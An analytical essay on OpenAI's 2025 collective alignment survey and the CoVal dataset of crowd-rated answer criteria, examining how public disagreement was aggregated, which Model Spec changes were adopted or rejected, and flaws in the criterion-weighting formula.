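In a comparison OpenAI published in August 2025, about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal response is debatable. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

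The 80% figure is an average, so it could mean that everyone disagreed with a fifth of the rankings or that a fifth of the people disagreed with nearly all of them. The second case would be a much stronger sign that the Spec neglects a particular group. OpenAI notes that the ranker had learned from human preference data, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the Spec.

OpenAI looked for changes that would bring the Spec closer to the participants' views. A researcher proposed the changes in one version of the process, and an AI model did in another. Staff then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It did not adopt two changes that many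 participants supported, which would have allowed more tailored political content and erotica for consenting adults.

OpenAI's explanation is that participants judged single prompts without having to consider wider effects, such as large-scale political persuasion. This is a reasonable ground for overriding a survey, but it means that the company judged those effects itself. OpenAI treated the public's preferences as reasons for a change and decided when other reasons outweighed them. It also did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

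The exercise made little use of disagreement between participants. OpenAI focused on preferences they shared and left their disagreements to later research, although it accepts that on some questions "no single default will satisfy everyone".

Hitzig and colleagues' dataset, which OpenAI released in January 2026, preserves more of the disagreement. The same participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The full version, CoVal-full, has about 15 criteria per prompt, including some that conflict. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include Islamic context. A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps at most four compatible criteria with high ratings. It resembles the court's ruling without the dissents, which CoVal-full would include. Hitzig and colleagues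 warn that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views among participants, and that any single score is a compromise when people are split.

In a later test with new answers, scores based on CoVal-full matched the crowd's ordering for 75% of pairs, and scores based on CoVal-core for 76%. The conflicting criteria therefore did not improve the predictions. But the researchers produced the crowd's ordering by averaging everyone's rankings, so a score could not gain credit for representing a minority.

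CoVal-full still gives considerable influence to criteria that only one person rated. The researchers multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated 6 on average contributes 6 × 2 = 12 points to the score of an answer that meets it, while one that a single person wrote and rated 10 contributes 10. Participants did not see the criteria that others wrote, so a rating of 10 could reflect a concern that many people share or one person's eccentric demand. The researchers would have to show the criterion to other participants to find out which.
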